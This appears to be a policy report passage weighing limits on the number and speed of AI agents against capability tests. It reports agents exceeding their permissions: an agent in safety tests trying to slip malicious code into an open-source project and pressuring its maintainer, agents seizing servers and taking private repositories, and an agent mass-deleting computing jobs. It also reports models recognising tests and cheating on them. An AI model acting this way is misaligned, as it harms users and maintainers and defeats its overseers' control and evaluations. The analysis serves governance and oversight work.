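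In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and pressured a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

The 19 unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, about five a day across all the runs. A person could have taken them all in one morning, so a limit set at human speed would not have prevented them. A cap on simultaneous instances would not have either, because a single agent carried out most of the activity. Some agents left messages and accounts that later ones found and used, but that only required the runs to overlap or follow one another.

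Running fewer tests would have made the behaviour less likely, though not by much. Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If runs are independent, ten runs have a 90% chance of including at least one such action, and three runs have about a 50% chance. The attempt on the open-source project happened in one of the 43 runs, and at that rate ten runs would have had a 21% chance of producing it. These rates are rough, since the runs were not fully independent and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Still, a cap low enough to make a difference would have left AISI with too few runs for useful measurements.

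The attempt was dangerous because one action could have affected everyone who installed the project. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have run on their computers without the agent doing anything more. A useful cap would have to block every such proposal that a person hasn't approved, which would make it a rule about permission.

As at Hugging Face, time to detection mattered more. AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring that would have caught it as it happened. It is now building such monitoring.

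### Two hundred deletions in ninety seconds

A speed limit does best in an incident where no human or agent was trying to do anything wrong. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, describes an agent that was deleting computing jobs it took to be useless. A fault made its deletion list match every job on the system, and it deleted about 200 in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some of the jobs were long training runs, and Malhotra says some may not have had saved progress to restart from.

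One instance did all this at about 133 deletions a minute. A person deleting a job every five minutes would have needed nearly 17 hours to do the same damage, and somebody would surely have complained within the first hour. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions. With a cap of 20 an hour, 90% of the jobs would have survived. Even a crude cap works on an agent that makes a mistake, because such an agent doesn't open new accounts or wait for its allowance to refill.

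A cap's effect still depends on how it counts deletions. After the accident, a neighbouring team at Anthropic introduced a cap on deletions per hour for each type of resource in each *namespace*, a separate section of a shared computer system. An agent has to ask a person to override the cap. Malhotra doesn't say how many namespaces the accident touched. But if the 200 jobs had been spread evenly over 20 namespaces, a cap of ten per namespace would have let the agent delete all of them. A cap of ten on the agent's own total would have stopped it after ten deletions.

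The jobs ran on Anthropic's own systems, so the deletions were not, strictly speaking, external actions, and a cap on external actions would not have covered them. Anthropic had a strong reason to fix the problem without such a cap, since its own engineers suffered the loss.

### Which limit would have mattered

The levels in the table are best guesses about what would have happened in each incident, and those for the two attacks are the least certain.

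| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face breach | AISI's tests | Clean-up agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | Number unpublished | Tens of thousands launched, about 700 in the attack | 122 runs, 10 with unsanctioned actions | One |
| **Speed** | Several requests a second at peak | About 160 actions an hour for the group | About five unsanctioned actions a day | 133 deletions a minute |
| **Total actions** | Unpublished | At least 17,600 | 19 unsanctioned | About 200, all internal |
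| **Harm** | A handful of successful intrusions among some 30 targets | Agents ran code on 41 servers and took four private code repositories | None found | Loss of work for some of about 20 engineers |
| **Cap on instances** | Little effect, unless the work needed many at once | 100 probably enough, 1,000 perhaps not | No effect at a useful level | No effect |
| **Cap on action rate** | Fewer targets at human speed for the whole group | Only at human speed or below for the whole group | No effect | A few tens of deletions an hour |
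| **Cap on total actions** | Probably fewer targets, at an unknown level | A few hundred for the group, if enforceable | No effect, except at zero for risky actions | A few tens of deletions |

For the espionage campaign, the most useful missing numbers are the total requests per target and the number of accounts. With both, we could tell whether a cap that ordinary customers never notice would have cut off a campaign against 30 organisations.

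### Who chose the number of agents

Only the espionage campaign involved a customer. OpenAI decided to launch tens of thousands of agents, AISI chose to make 122 runs, and an engineer at Anthropic gave the clean-up agent his own access rights. A limit on what customers may run would not have applied in the other three cases.

A rule that took effect when a company released a model would have missed the first two as well. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and AISI tested its models in configurations that nobody can buy. Covering such cases would require some check on how developers and testers themselves use agents.

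A provider can also lift its own limits when it sees a reason to. METR asked OpenAI to raise the rate limits on the model it was using to analyse the evidence, which included about 1,300 very long records of agents' runs. METR spent roughly $400,000 worth of free credits in six days. A cap without exceptions would also have slowed the investigation of a large incident.

The volume of agent activity gave OpenAI a warning before the breach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the company's internal network during an earlier round of the same test. Staff linked the scanning to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity overloaded a shared internal server. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and made repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by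 the following evening agents were exchanging messages again.

Counting what agents do can therefore help even where no cap applies, if someone acts on the count. At Anthropic, Malhotra's team tracks how many investigations into failed software tests an agent opens each hour. One morning, each investigation looked reasonable by itself, but the number rose far above normal. An automatic alert went to the engineer on call, who could see that dozens of failures had a single cause. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity from the July attack only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

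## Why limit volume instead of testing skill, and what has been proposed?

Volume limits would have helped in only some of the incidents of 2025 and 2026, so the case for them depends partly on how well capability ceilings work. A ceiling is no more reliable than the test used to enforce it, and several things can make a test score misleading.

One reason to limit volume is that models are getting better at recognising tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that an OpenAI model showed signs of recognising a test in 2% of cases early in one training run and in 20.6% by the end. A model that recognises a test may still do its best, but an evaluator who sees a low score can't easily tell a weak model from one that held back. Counting actions avoids this problem, because a mail server's count of the messages it receives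 is accurate whatever the sender believed about being watched.

The scoring rules can also change the result. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. With a ceiling of 40 hours, a working week, a regulator would have had to permit the model under the first rule and forbid it under the second.

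A score also depends on how much compute the tester allows, as AISI's simulated cyberattacks showed. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, gives a rule of thumb for this. According to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. In orders of magnitude (powers of ten), this is

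effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP above which EU law treats a model as highly capable. Given 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference compute, it would perform like a model trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 orders of magnitude). By the same rule, about 27 times the usual inference compute would be enough to match a model at the EU threshold.

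OpenAI has already demonstrated increases of this size by running o3 with 10,000 times the compute of o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord notes that many ways of using extra inference compute eventually stop helping. They also help most on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

Ord criticizes thresholds on training compute, but a skill test has the same weakness. Its result holds only for the test's budget, which a user with more money can exceed. He points out that a threshold covering inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on which model it is, and he expects that to be harder to govern. A volume limit has this difficulty too, since it is a rule about use.

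His argument also suggests capping compute instead of instances. An operator with 10^16 FLOP/s could run 1,000 copies at 10^13 FLOP/s each or ten copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each. By Ord's rule, the hundredfold increase in compute per copy is worth 1.4 orders of magnitude of training. A cap of 100 instances would rule out the thousand copies but allow the ten stronger ones, and a skill test at the ordinary compute budget would underestimate those ten. A cap on total compute would constrain the operator in both cases.

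### Harm that takes few actions

Unlike volume limits, skill tests can catch an agent that does great harm in a handful of actions. An agent that gives its user a workable method for making a pathogen may take no external actions, in which case *A* is zero and every volume limit permits it. An evaluator can ask the model the relevant questions before release, and the developer can then decide not to release it.

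High scores are also more trustworthy than low ones, because a model can hide a skill but can hardly fake one without cheating. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, but a capability ceiling relies on them for both.

### Aguirre's caps on compute

This report has already mentioned Anthony Aguirre's liability scheme, with its "safe harbor" for weak agents, and his hard caps on computation. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, gives the figures for those caps.

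The appendices to Aguirre's essay define autonomy, generality and intelligence, the three properties behind the liability scheme. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight, as driverless cars and trading bots do. It has strong generality if it can handle a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, as GPT-4 can. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins. None of these definitions includes the number of copies running.

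His limits on compute are separate from these properties. Companies would have to report the compute behind any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. At first they would submit good-faith estimates every quarter, and eventually a cryptographic record would accompany each output. Governments would also set hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which any system produces outputs. They could adjust both caps later.

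Aguirre treats compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, and he concedes that a cap is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He also expects the caps to weaken as chips and algorithms improve. One study he cites found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for agents, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would in five years allow performance that takes about 10^22 FLOP/s today.

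Whether the cap on running speed limits the number of agents depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre's appendix defines the *Inference Compute Rate* for a series of outputs as the compute that goes into the next output divided by the time between that output and the previous one. This counts all compute that could have changed the output, including the work of other AI models that fed into it, back to the last point at which a person significantly changed the input.

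Suppose that one instance produces 100 tokens every two seconds and spends 2 × 10^13 FLOP on them, a rate of 10^13 FLOP/s. A thousand copies that work separately produce a thousand series of outputs, each at 10^13 FLOP/s, so on this reading the cap would never limit their number. If the copies exchange messages, the work of one counts towards the outputs of the others, with odd results. When an agent reads a message that took a colleague an hour to produce, the whole hour of compute counts towards the reader's next output, and its rate jumps to about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s for two seconds.

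Other parts of the proposal suggest a broader reading. Aguirre writes that, for a single model running steadily, the rate is approximately the speed of the whole cluster of chips that runs it, and one cluster may serve thousands of unrelated users. Under his hardware rules, which also apply to clusters, any group of chips with high-speed connections that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Chips with built-in security features could enforce this requirement.

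When developers train several models and people discard some as failures, the discarded models do not count towards the compute of the model that is kept. If regulators applied this exemption to agents' attempts, an operator could run 100 copies, pick the best result by hand and count the compute of only one.

### How many agents fit under the cap

On the broader reading, in which every copy on a cluster counts, it is easy to work out how many agents the cap would allow. Assume that a model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token and that each instance produces 50 tokens a second. One instance then uses

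2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s

and the number that fits under the cap is

10^20 / 10^13 = 10^7

or ten million instances. If each takes two external actions a minute around the clock, as in the earlier example, together they take 28.8 billion actions a day. That is the daily output of 300 million people at desks.

The per-token figure applies to a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Fifty tokens a second is about six times the speed of human thought in Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers.

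The calculation leaves out the compute for reading instructions and earlier work, which can be large for agents with long histories. It also assumes that the chips run at full speed, which they seldom do. If each agent therefore needs ten times as much computing capacity, the cap allows one million agents. Under Aguirre's earlier estimates for single copies, it would allow about 33,000 copies of the original GPT-4 but only one of o3 working on hard puzzles. More copies of a smaller model can run under the cap. If Qwen3.8-27B, the model in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, the cap allows about 37 million copies.

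The cap is therefore tight for the systems that use the most compute and very loose for the agents that use little compute, which volume limits are supposed to restrain. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which gives the following conversions for agents that each use 10^13 FLOP/s.

| Limit | FLOP/s | Instances | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's hard cap | 10^20 | 10 million | 100,000 |
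| The highest level at which he would exempt small systems from strict liability | 10^19 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| His threshold for reporting | 10^18 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| A cap of 1,000 agents | 10^16 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A cap of 100 agents | 10^15 | 100 | 1 |

By these figures, a launch of 20,000 agents, the low end of what OpenAI started before the Hugging Face breach, uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a fifth of the reporting threshold. OpenAI's model was probably much larger than the one assumed here. If it needed ten times the compute, the launch would have passed the reporting threshold but used only a fiftieth of the cap.

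A lower cap would be harder to enforce on people who own their chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists Aguirre's two thresholds alongside two proposed by Miotti and colleagues, 10^19 and 10^17 FLOP/s, which correspond to a million and 10,000 agents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as governments lower such limits, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unmanageable. Satellites reliably detect AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A thousand agents need ten H100s, which at the same power per chip draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as an electric shower.

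A limit at this level would be much easier to apply to a model provider's customers, because providers already count tokens. For the model assumed here, 10^16 FLOP/s is 50,000 tokens a second, or 3 million a minute.

### Osogami's cap on consecutive actions

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would limit how many actions an agent takes before a person has to be involved. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, considers limits on inference compute first and rejects them as insufficient for four reasons:

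- Researchers know much less about how performance grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship depends heavily on the task and the model.
- Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other. This raises the chance that one copy solves the task, and also the chance that one finds a loophole with catastrophic results.
- It is often unclear what one run is, because an agent can store its results and another agent can use them later.
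- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take long reasoning, so the same ability needs less and less compute.

Uncertainty about performance matters most if the limit is meant to hold down capability. If it is meant to hold down the number of copies, setting it requires only a rough estimate of the compute each copy uses, so Osogami's first objection is weaker. His last objection applies in both cases, because if agents learn to do the same work with a tenth of the compute, a fixed cap allows ten times as many of them. Separate copies run by different people are a problem for any limit, including his own.

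In its simplest form, his rule allows agents to take up to T consecutive actions if experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low existential risk. An agent that has not reached its goal after T actions may consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

Osogami puts this more formally. Let *z* be a sequence of actions, and let g be an unknown function such that *z* is "acceptable", meaning low in existential risk, exactly when g(z) ≤ 0. Let d measure the distance between two sequences, and assume that g never changes by more than the distance. A sequence is "strongly acceptable" if every sequence within a distance ε of it is acceptable. If Z₀ is the set of sequences known to be strongly acceptable, a regulator can permit every *z* for which

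min d(z, z₀) ≤ ε, taking the minimum over all z₀ in Z₀

For example, Z₀ could be all sequences of up to 1,000 actions, d the difference in length, and ε = 1. The regulator could then permit sequences of 1,001 actions.

When length is used as the distance, any two sequences of the same length are at distance zero, so the assumption about g implies that they are equally safe, even if one sends a thousand newsletters and the other a thousand blackmail letters. Osogami relies on developers to exclude inherently dangerous actions from what the agent can do. He also assumes that no single remaining action can cause a catastrophe from a safe starting point, and that the shorter sequences leave the world in a safe state. He acknowledges that these assumptions fail for some sets of actions and that only evidence can support them.

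Osogami's rule needs trustworthy evidence about how agents behave instead of a skill test, but that evidence is also hard to collect. An agent with ten possible actions has 10^10 possible sequences of ten actions, so trials can cover only a sample. If *n* trials pass without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, so it would take about three million such trials to show that the risk is below one in a million. Osogami warns that an agent may also recognise a test and behave well, or behave well until a date it has chosen in advance.

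Extending the limit one action at a time would also be slow. Going from 100 actions to 1,000 would take 900 rounds, or more than 17 years at one round a week. A larger ε would speed this up. Osogami says he intends to slow the expansion of autonomy.

Limiting how many steps an agent takes in one run gives people regular chances to correct its mistakes. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a paper based partly on interviews with staff at AI companies, quotes an industry leader who describes the harm as the probability of an error times the number of steps. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps, it makes ten errors on average in 1,000 steps, and the chance of making none is about 1 in 23,000. Ten runs of 100 steps contain just as many errors on average, but people can correct them between runs, before later steps build on them.

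The cap limits each instance's consecutive actions between checks (r × t) but not the number of agents (*N*), so an operator could still raise the total by running more agents. For agents that work together, Osogami proposes joining their actions into one "action graph" and limiting its total size in the same way. A central controller could count the actions of all the agents. Without one, they would have to report their actions to each other. He has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance.

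That gap matters in the Hugging Face case, where only a limit on the whole group could have ended the attack early. OpenAI believed the agents were isolated from each other, so nobody would have been counting them as a group.

Osogami would let developers propose which actions count towards the limit. They could count only those with tangible effects outside the agent, such as requests to other services. Developers would submit the list of permitted actions, the limit and the safety evidence to a regulator. Under his proposal, agents would track their own actions and shut down at the limit, and developers who evade the rules would face penalties.

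### Ceilings on agency and limits on permission

The "agency level" in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* has three parts: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking anyone) and goal persistence (how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles). It does not measure compute or the number of actions.

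The paper proposes measuring these inside the model. Researchers would train probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to score each part. A controller would then push that activity in a particular direction until the score reached a target between −1 and 1. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing and doesn't give a number for the ceiling.

A low ceiling on persistence could reduce volume indirectly, since an agent that gives up early makes fewer attempts. But an operator can restart the agent or start another. The ceiling seems better suited to restraining agents that pursue goals nobody gave them than to restraining operators who want as many attempts as possible.

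Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, would restrict what agents are permitted to do. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C, the set of actions open to the agent) from 0 to 1 and describes an agent's impact as

IKC + KC + C = C × (IK + K + 1)

The formula multiplies everything else by control, so halving control halves an agent's impact regardless of its intelligence. But if K is 0.8, raising intelligence from 0.2 to 1 increases impact by only about a third. Luuk designed the formula to behave this way, so it illustrates his view but is not evidence for it.

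His simulations are more informative about speed. In them, an agent searches for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another, and each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. Intelligence is the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. In the digital scenario, nine in ten hypotheses were useless, and an agent with an intelligence of 0.9 finished 8.6 times as fast as one with 0.1. When Luuk made 10 of the 100 steps wait for authorisation, the more intelligent agent finished only 2.8 times as fast.

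Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces this. If the able agent needs 1 unit of time and the ordinary one 8.6, delays that add 3.2 units to both raise their times to 4.2 and 11.8, a ratio of 2.8. An agent that picks almost at random originally took 77.2 units, and with the same delay it takes about 19 times as long as the able agent, compared with 18.0 in the simulation. Waiting for permission adds the same time for every agent, but that is a much larger share of a fast agent's time.

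This is a good reason to require authorisation for important steps without first measuring an agent's skill. But the simulation has only one agent, and a group could request several authorisations at once and wait for them together. Luuk's control also specifies which actions an agent may take, so permission to send email covers a million messages as well as one. Some cap on the number would still be necessary, and Luuk does call for limits on an agent's total impact as well as on its permitted actions.

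*Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, a Common Dreams opinion piece published after the Hugging Face breach, makes a similar case to American lawmakers. It argues that developers would spend years debating what "human-level" means, whereas anyone can check whether an agent can access a protected database or spend money. It recommends rate limits along with human approval, logging and shutdown mechanisms for agents with more authority, but gives no figures.

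### No numeric limit in force

As of December 2026, no AI law, accord or safety policy published by an AI lab appears to set a numeric limit on how many agents someone may run or how many actions those agents may take. Model providers do set quotas for their customers, but these are commercial terms that the providers can change.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to counting use. Its Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". One criterion is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This threshold counts customers, however many agents each one runs, so a model with a single customer running a million agents does not meet it. Meeting the threshold may lead to extra duties for the provider,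 such as assessing and reducing risks, but not to a cap on use.

The rest of the Act fits agents poorly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as "high-risk" ones, a category that depends largely on what the system is meant for. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's boundaries and risks stay fairly stable after release. That assumption does not hold for an agent whose owner can go from one copy to 10,000 overnight.

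President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and press accounts mention no limit on the number or speed of agents. Anthropic and OpenAI base the main thresholds in their safety policies on what a model can do, as a capability ceiling would.

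Most proposals for new laws don't limit the number or speed of agents. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft that would let the US government block a model's release if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI. Bulk fraud that took $1,000 from each of a million people would cause $1 billion in damage but might not fit any of these causes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are promoting a bill that would limit skill by banning systems that surpass human cognition. Mohanty expects hundreds of thousands of agents, if not millions, to be interacting with people and each other by the end of 2027, but none of his six recommendations is a cap on their number.

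One recent proposal sets a numerical speed limit, although it applies to developing AI and not to what agents do in the world. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. That would allow at most four to six generations of models a year. Even during the wait, the company could run as many copies on other work as its chips allowed.

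## What would be counted, and who could enforce the limit?

A law that capped the number of agents would have to define what counts as one agent, and a cap on actions would have to define what counts as one action. Both are hard to define, and a careless definition would let an operator do far more than the rule intended without breaking it.

### Counting agents

Agent instances are easy to count when each user has one chat, but harder to count when agents delegate. According to *Beyond Training*, a survey by Samar Ansari, OpenAI's software for building agents lets a manager agent either call specialist agents as tools or hand the whole conversation over to a specialist. A manager with five specialists might count as one agent or as six. After several handovers, many agents have worked on the same conversation, but only one at a time.

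Long jobs cause a similar problem. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, some providers condense the older part so the agent can continue. Chan and colleagues tie an instance to its context window, so an agent that works like this for a week might count as one instance or as dozens.

Even an accurate count of instances can be a poor measure of activity. One instance producing 500 tokens a second matches the output of ten producing 50 each, so a cap on instances gives an advantage to operators who pay for faster ones.

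A count of agents can also greatly overstate their activity. Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and programs, lets a customer have "tens of millions" of agents running at once on one account. According to Cloudflare's *Limits*, this is possible because each agent corresponds to a stored object. Each agent gets 30 seconds of computing time, but the allowance resets with every new request, and time spent waiting for a model's reply does not use it up. If ten million of these agents shared one fourth-tier Anthropic account, which allows 4,000 requests a minute, each would get a reply about once every 42 hours. A thousand agents that each got four replies a minute would use the model just as much.

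When agents can start other agents, a count of them can quickly go out of date. *Rate Limiting Controls* describes how GitHub, a site where programmers store and develop code, limits the agents that work on its customers' projects. It gives the example of a job that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. If that continued, the tenth generation would have 59,049 agents. GitHub therefore lets a job assign work to only one agent by default, although the project's owner can raise the number. It also imposes a ten-second wait between assignments, which nobody can switch off. The wait would do little by itself, because if each agent took 20 seconds to start its three successors and nothing else delayed them, the tenth generation would be complete after 200 seconds.

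A limit can avoid most of these questions by giving all of an operator's agents a single shared allowance of actions. If one agent starts five others, all six draw on the same allowance, so it doesn't matter whether they count as one agent or six.

### Counting actions

Actions are also hard to count. One request to a mailing service can send a message to 10,000 people, while buying one train ticket may take thirty requests to a website. A rule that counted requests would treat buying the ticket as thirty times as much activity as the mass mailing.

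One solution is to give each action a weight that reflects its effect and how hard it is to undo:

weight = number affected × seriousness for each × difficulty of undoing

The numbers in this table are invented to show how such a scheme would work.

| Action | Number affected | Seriousness | Difficulty of undoing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing an order that the buyer can cancel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
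| Emailing one person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Emailing 10,000 people in one call | 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Deleting a computing job that has saved its progress | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Deleting a job that has not | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |

The weight is proportional to the number of people affected, so an operator gains nothing by combining 10,000 emails into one call or splitting them across many calls.

An action can be weighted accurately only if enough is known about its effects. A mail server can count a message's recipients. But when one of AISI's test agents tried to add malicious code to a public project, the right weight depended on how many people would later install the project, which may be impossible to know in advance. Operators can also lower the weight of an action by making it easier to undo. OpenPort, a research protocol that Ansari cites, requires agents to first write a draft that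 can be discarded.

GitHub already uses a crude form of weighting. It sets a default maximum of one for operations that can multiply, such as assigning work to an agent or starting another job, and lets project owners require a person's approval for sensitive operations.

### The token bucket

Once a unit is chosen, someone has to decide how many units an operator may use and how quickly. The most common method is the *token bucket*, in which tokens are credits, not the word fragments that models produce.

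Imagine a bucket that holds at most 20 credits and starts full. Each action uses one credit. Every ten seconds the system adds one, unless the bucket is already full. When the bucket is empty, the next action has to wait or fails. If *b* is the size of the bucket and *s* the number of seconds between new credits, the number of actions in any period of *t* seconds is at most

b + t / s

For an hour, this is 20 + 3,600 / 10 = 380 actions.

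The size of the bucket limits sudden bursts, and the refill rate limits what an operator can do over a long period. A simple counter that allowed 380 actions an hour and reset on the hour would be much weaker against bursts, because an agent could take 380 actions in the last minute of one hour and 380 more in the first minute of the next. With the bucket, it could take at most 32 in those two minutes.

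This bucket would have slowed the Anthropic agent that deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds. The agent could have deleted at most 29 in that time, and deleting all 200 would have taken half an hour. But the same bucket would not have slowed the breach of Hugging Face, even if all 700 attackers had shared it, because they could have taken the 17,600 recorded actions in about 49 hours, less than half the time they actually took. In an eight-hour day the bucket allows 2,900 actions, about 30 times as many as the person at a desk. A limit near human speed would add only one credit every five minutes.

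When actions are weighted, each one uses credits equal to its weight. The system then limits the volume of small actions, while any action that needs more credits than the bucket can hold requires separate approval from a person. For example, an email to 10,000 people would use 20,000 credits, so an agent with a bucket of 20 could send it only with that approval.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* confirms that the company uses a token bucket that refills continuously, with the limit set for each customer organisation. A limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one a second, so short bursts can exceed it. Setting the limit for the organisation rather than for each agent matters because a thousand agents, each with a bucket of 20 like the one above, could take 20,000 actions at once and 380,000 in an hour.

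### A thousand agents from four places

A model provider, a cloud company, the maker or licensor of the chips, or the receiving services could each enforce a limit, but each would count something different.

In the earlier example, 1,000 agents each take two external actions a minute for eight hours, or 960,000 in total. Assume that each action needs five requests to the model, one for each step of the customer service agent described at the start, and that each agent uses 10^13 FLOP/s, as in the calculations about Aguirre's caps.

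| Place | What it can count | What the thousand agents amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and tokens | 10,000 requests a minute, 2.5 times Anthropic's fourth-tier limit |
| Cloud company renting out chips | Chips and hours | Ten H100 chips for eight hours |
| Chip | Arithmetic operations | About 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP on each of ten chips |
| Receiving services | Actions that reach them | 96 each, if the agents spread them over 10,000 services |

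In the last row, every service receives exactly what one person at a desk would do in a working day.

### Model providers

A model provider has the text that goes into and comes out of its model, including the model's instructions to use tools. The customer's software usually carries out those instructions, so the provider doesn't always know what happened next. It also misses steps that ordinary code takes without calling the model, and anything agents do with another company's model. The provider can slow, suspend or cut off any customer, and Ansari reports that Anthropic's usage policy provides for all three.

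The provider's records may also be incomplete. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can keep their content out of them.

Providers' published limits are far above human speed. Anthropic's fourth-tier limit of 4,000 requests a minute allows 5.76 million requests a day. At five requests for each external action, that is about 1.15 million actions, or the daily output of 12,000 people at desks. Even the first-tier limit of 50 requests a minute allows the output of 150 people. A limit set at one person's output would be 480 requests a day.

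For many customers, the spending limit is tighter than the request limit. Anthropic's standard fourth tier caps spending at $200,000 a month. A customer who made every permitted request for 30 days would make 172.8 million requests and could afford only about a tenth of a cent for each. At one cent per request, the customer would reach the spending limit after 20 million requests, equivalent to about 1,400 people at desks. Customers who want to spend more can arrange to pay by monthly invoice.

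Counting calls can also understate the work being done. Anthropic accepts batches, in which one call contains up to 100,000 requests. A first-tier customer, limited to 50 requests a minute, would need about 33 hours to submit that many one by one. Batches suit jobs like writing 100,000 personalised messages, but not an agent that has to see the result of one step before it chooses the next.

Providers set these limits mainly for billing and to divide computing capacity among customers, but also to prevent abuse. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists protection against abuse as a reason, but its example is a flood of requests that overloads OpenAI's own service. Even 50 requests a minute can do a lot of harm to other people's services. Anthropic describes its starting limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse, and these limits rise automatically as a customer builds up a history of use.

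OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers automatically as they buy more credit. In May 2026, according to Ansari, the published threshold for its top tier was $1,000. Past payment is some evidence that a customer is genuine, but a fraudster with a profitable scheme can also pay. A limit meant for safety would instead rise as the provider learned who the customer was and what the agents were doing.

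Two existing controls come closer to what a volume limit would need. Anthropic refuses some requests when a customer's use rises sharply, even if it is still below the published limit. That would interfere with somebody who went from one agent to thousands overnight, but not somebody who did it gradually. Google, which also runs agents' code for customers, allows 1,000 isolated environments in each region unless the customer asks for more. By contrast, for agents that it hosts itself, Anthropic limits the rate of requests to 300 a minute for creating and 600 a minute for reading, so a customer could make 432,000 creation requests a day.

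### Cloud companies

Cloud providers rent out computers, and the largest also sell access to other companies' models. When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the provider can count and refuse requests, and it can add its own rules to the developer's. For example, Google logs prompts and replies for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos, regardless of how long the developer keeps its own records.

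It isn't always obvious which company sets the limit. Amazon publishes quotas for each model and region on Bedrock, its platform for many developers' models. On another Amazon product, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic manages the limits, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. There, the first-tier limits apply to each workspace, while a customer who buys directly from Anthropic has one set of limits for the whole organisation. A company that bought the same model through several channels could have an allowance from each, and nobody has a duty to add them up.

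A cloud company that rents out bare chips knows only who the customer is, how many chips they have and for how long. It can work out the maximum number of agents from the number of chips, since ten H100s can run about a thousand agents of the size assumed here. But the same ten chips might be recommending products for an online shop, and the company can't tell which without inspecting the customer's work. A cap on rented chips would therefore restrict both uses. The company can cut off any of its customers, but it can't stop people who run agents on their own hardware.

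### Chips

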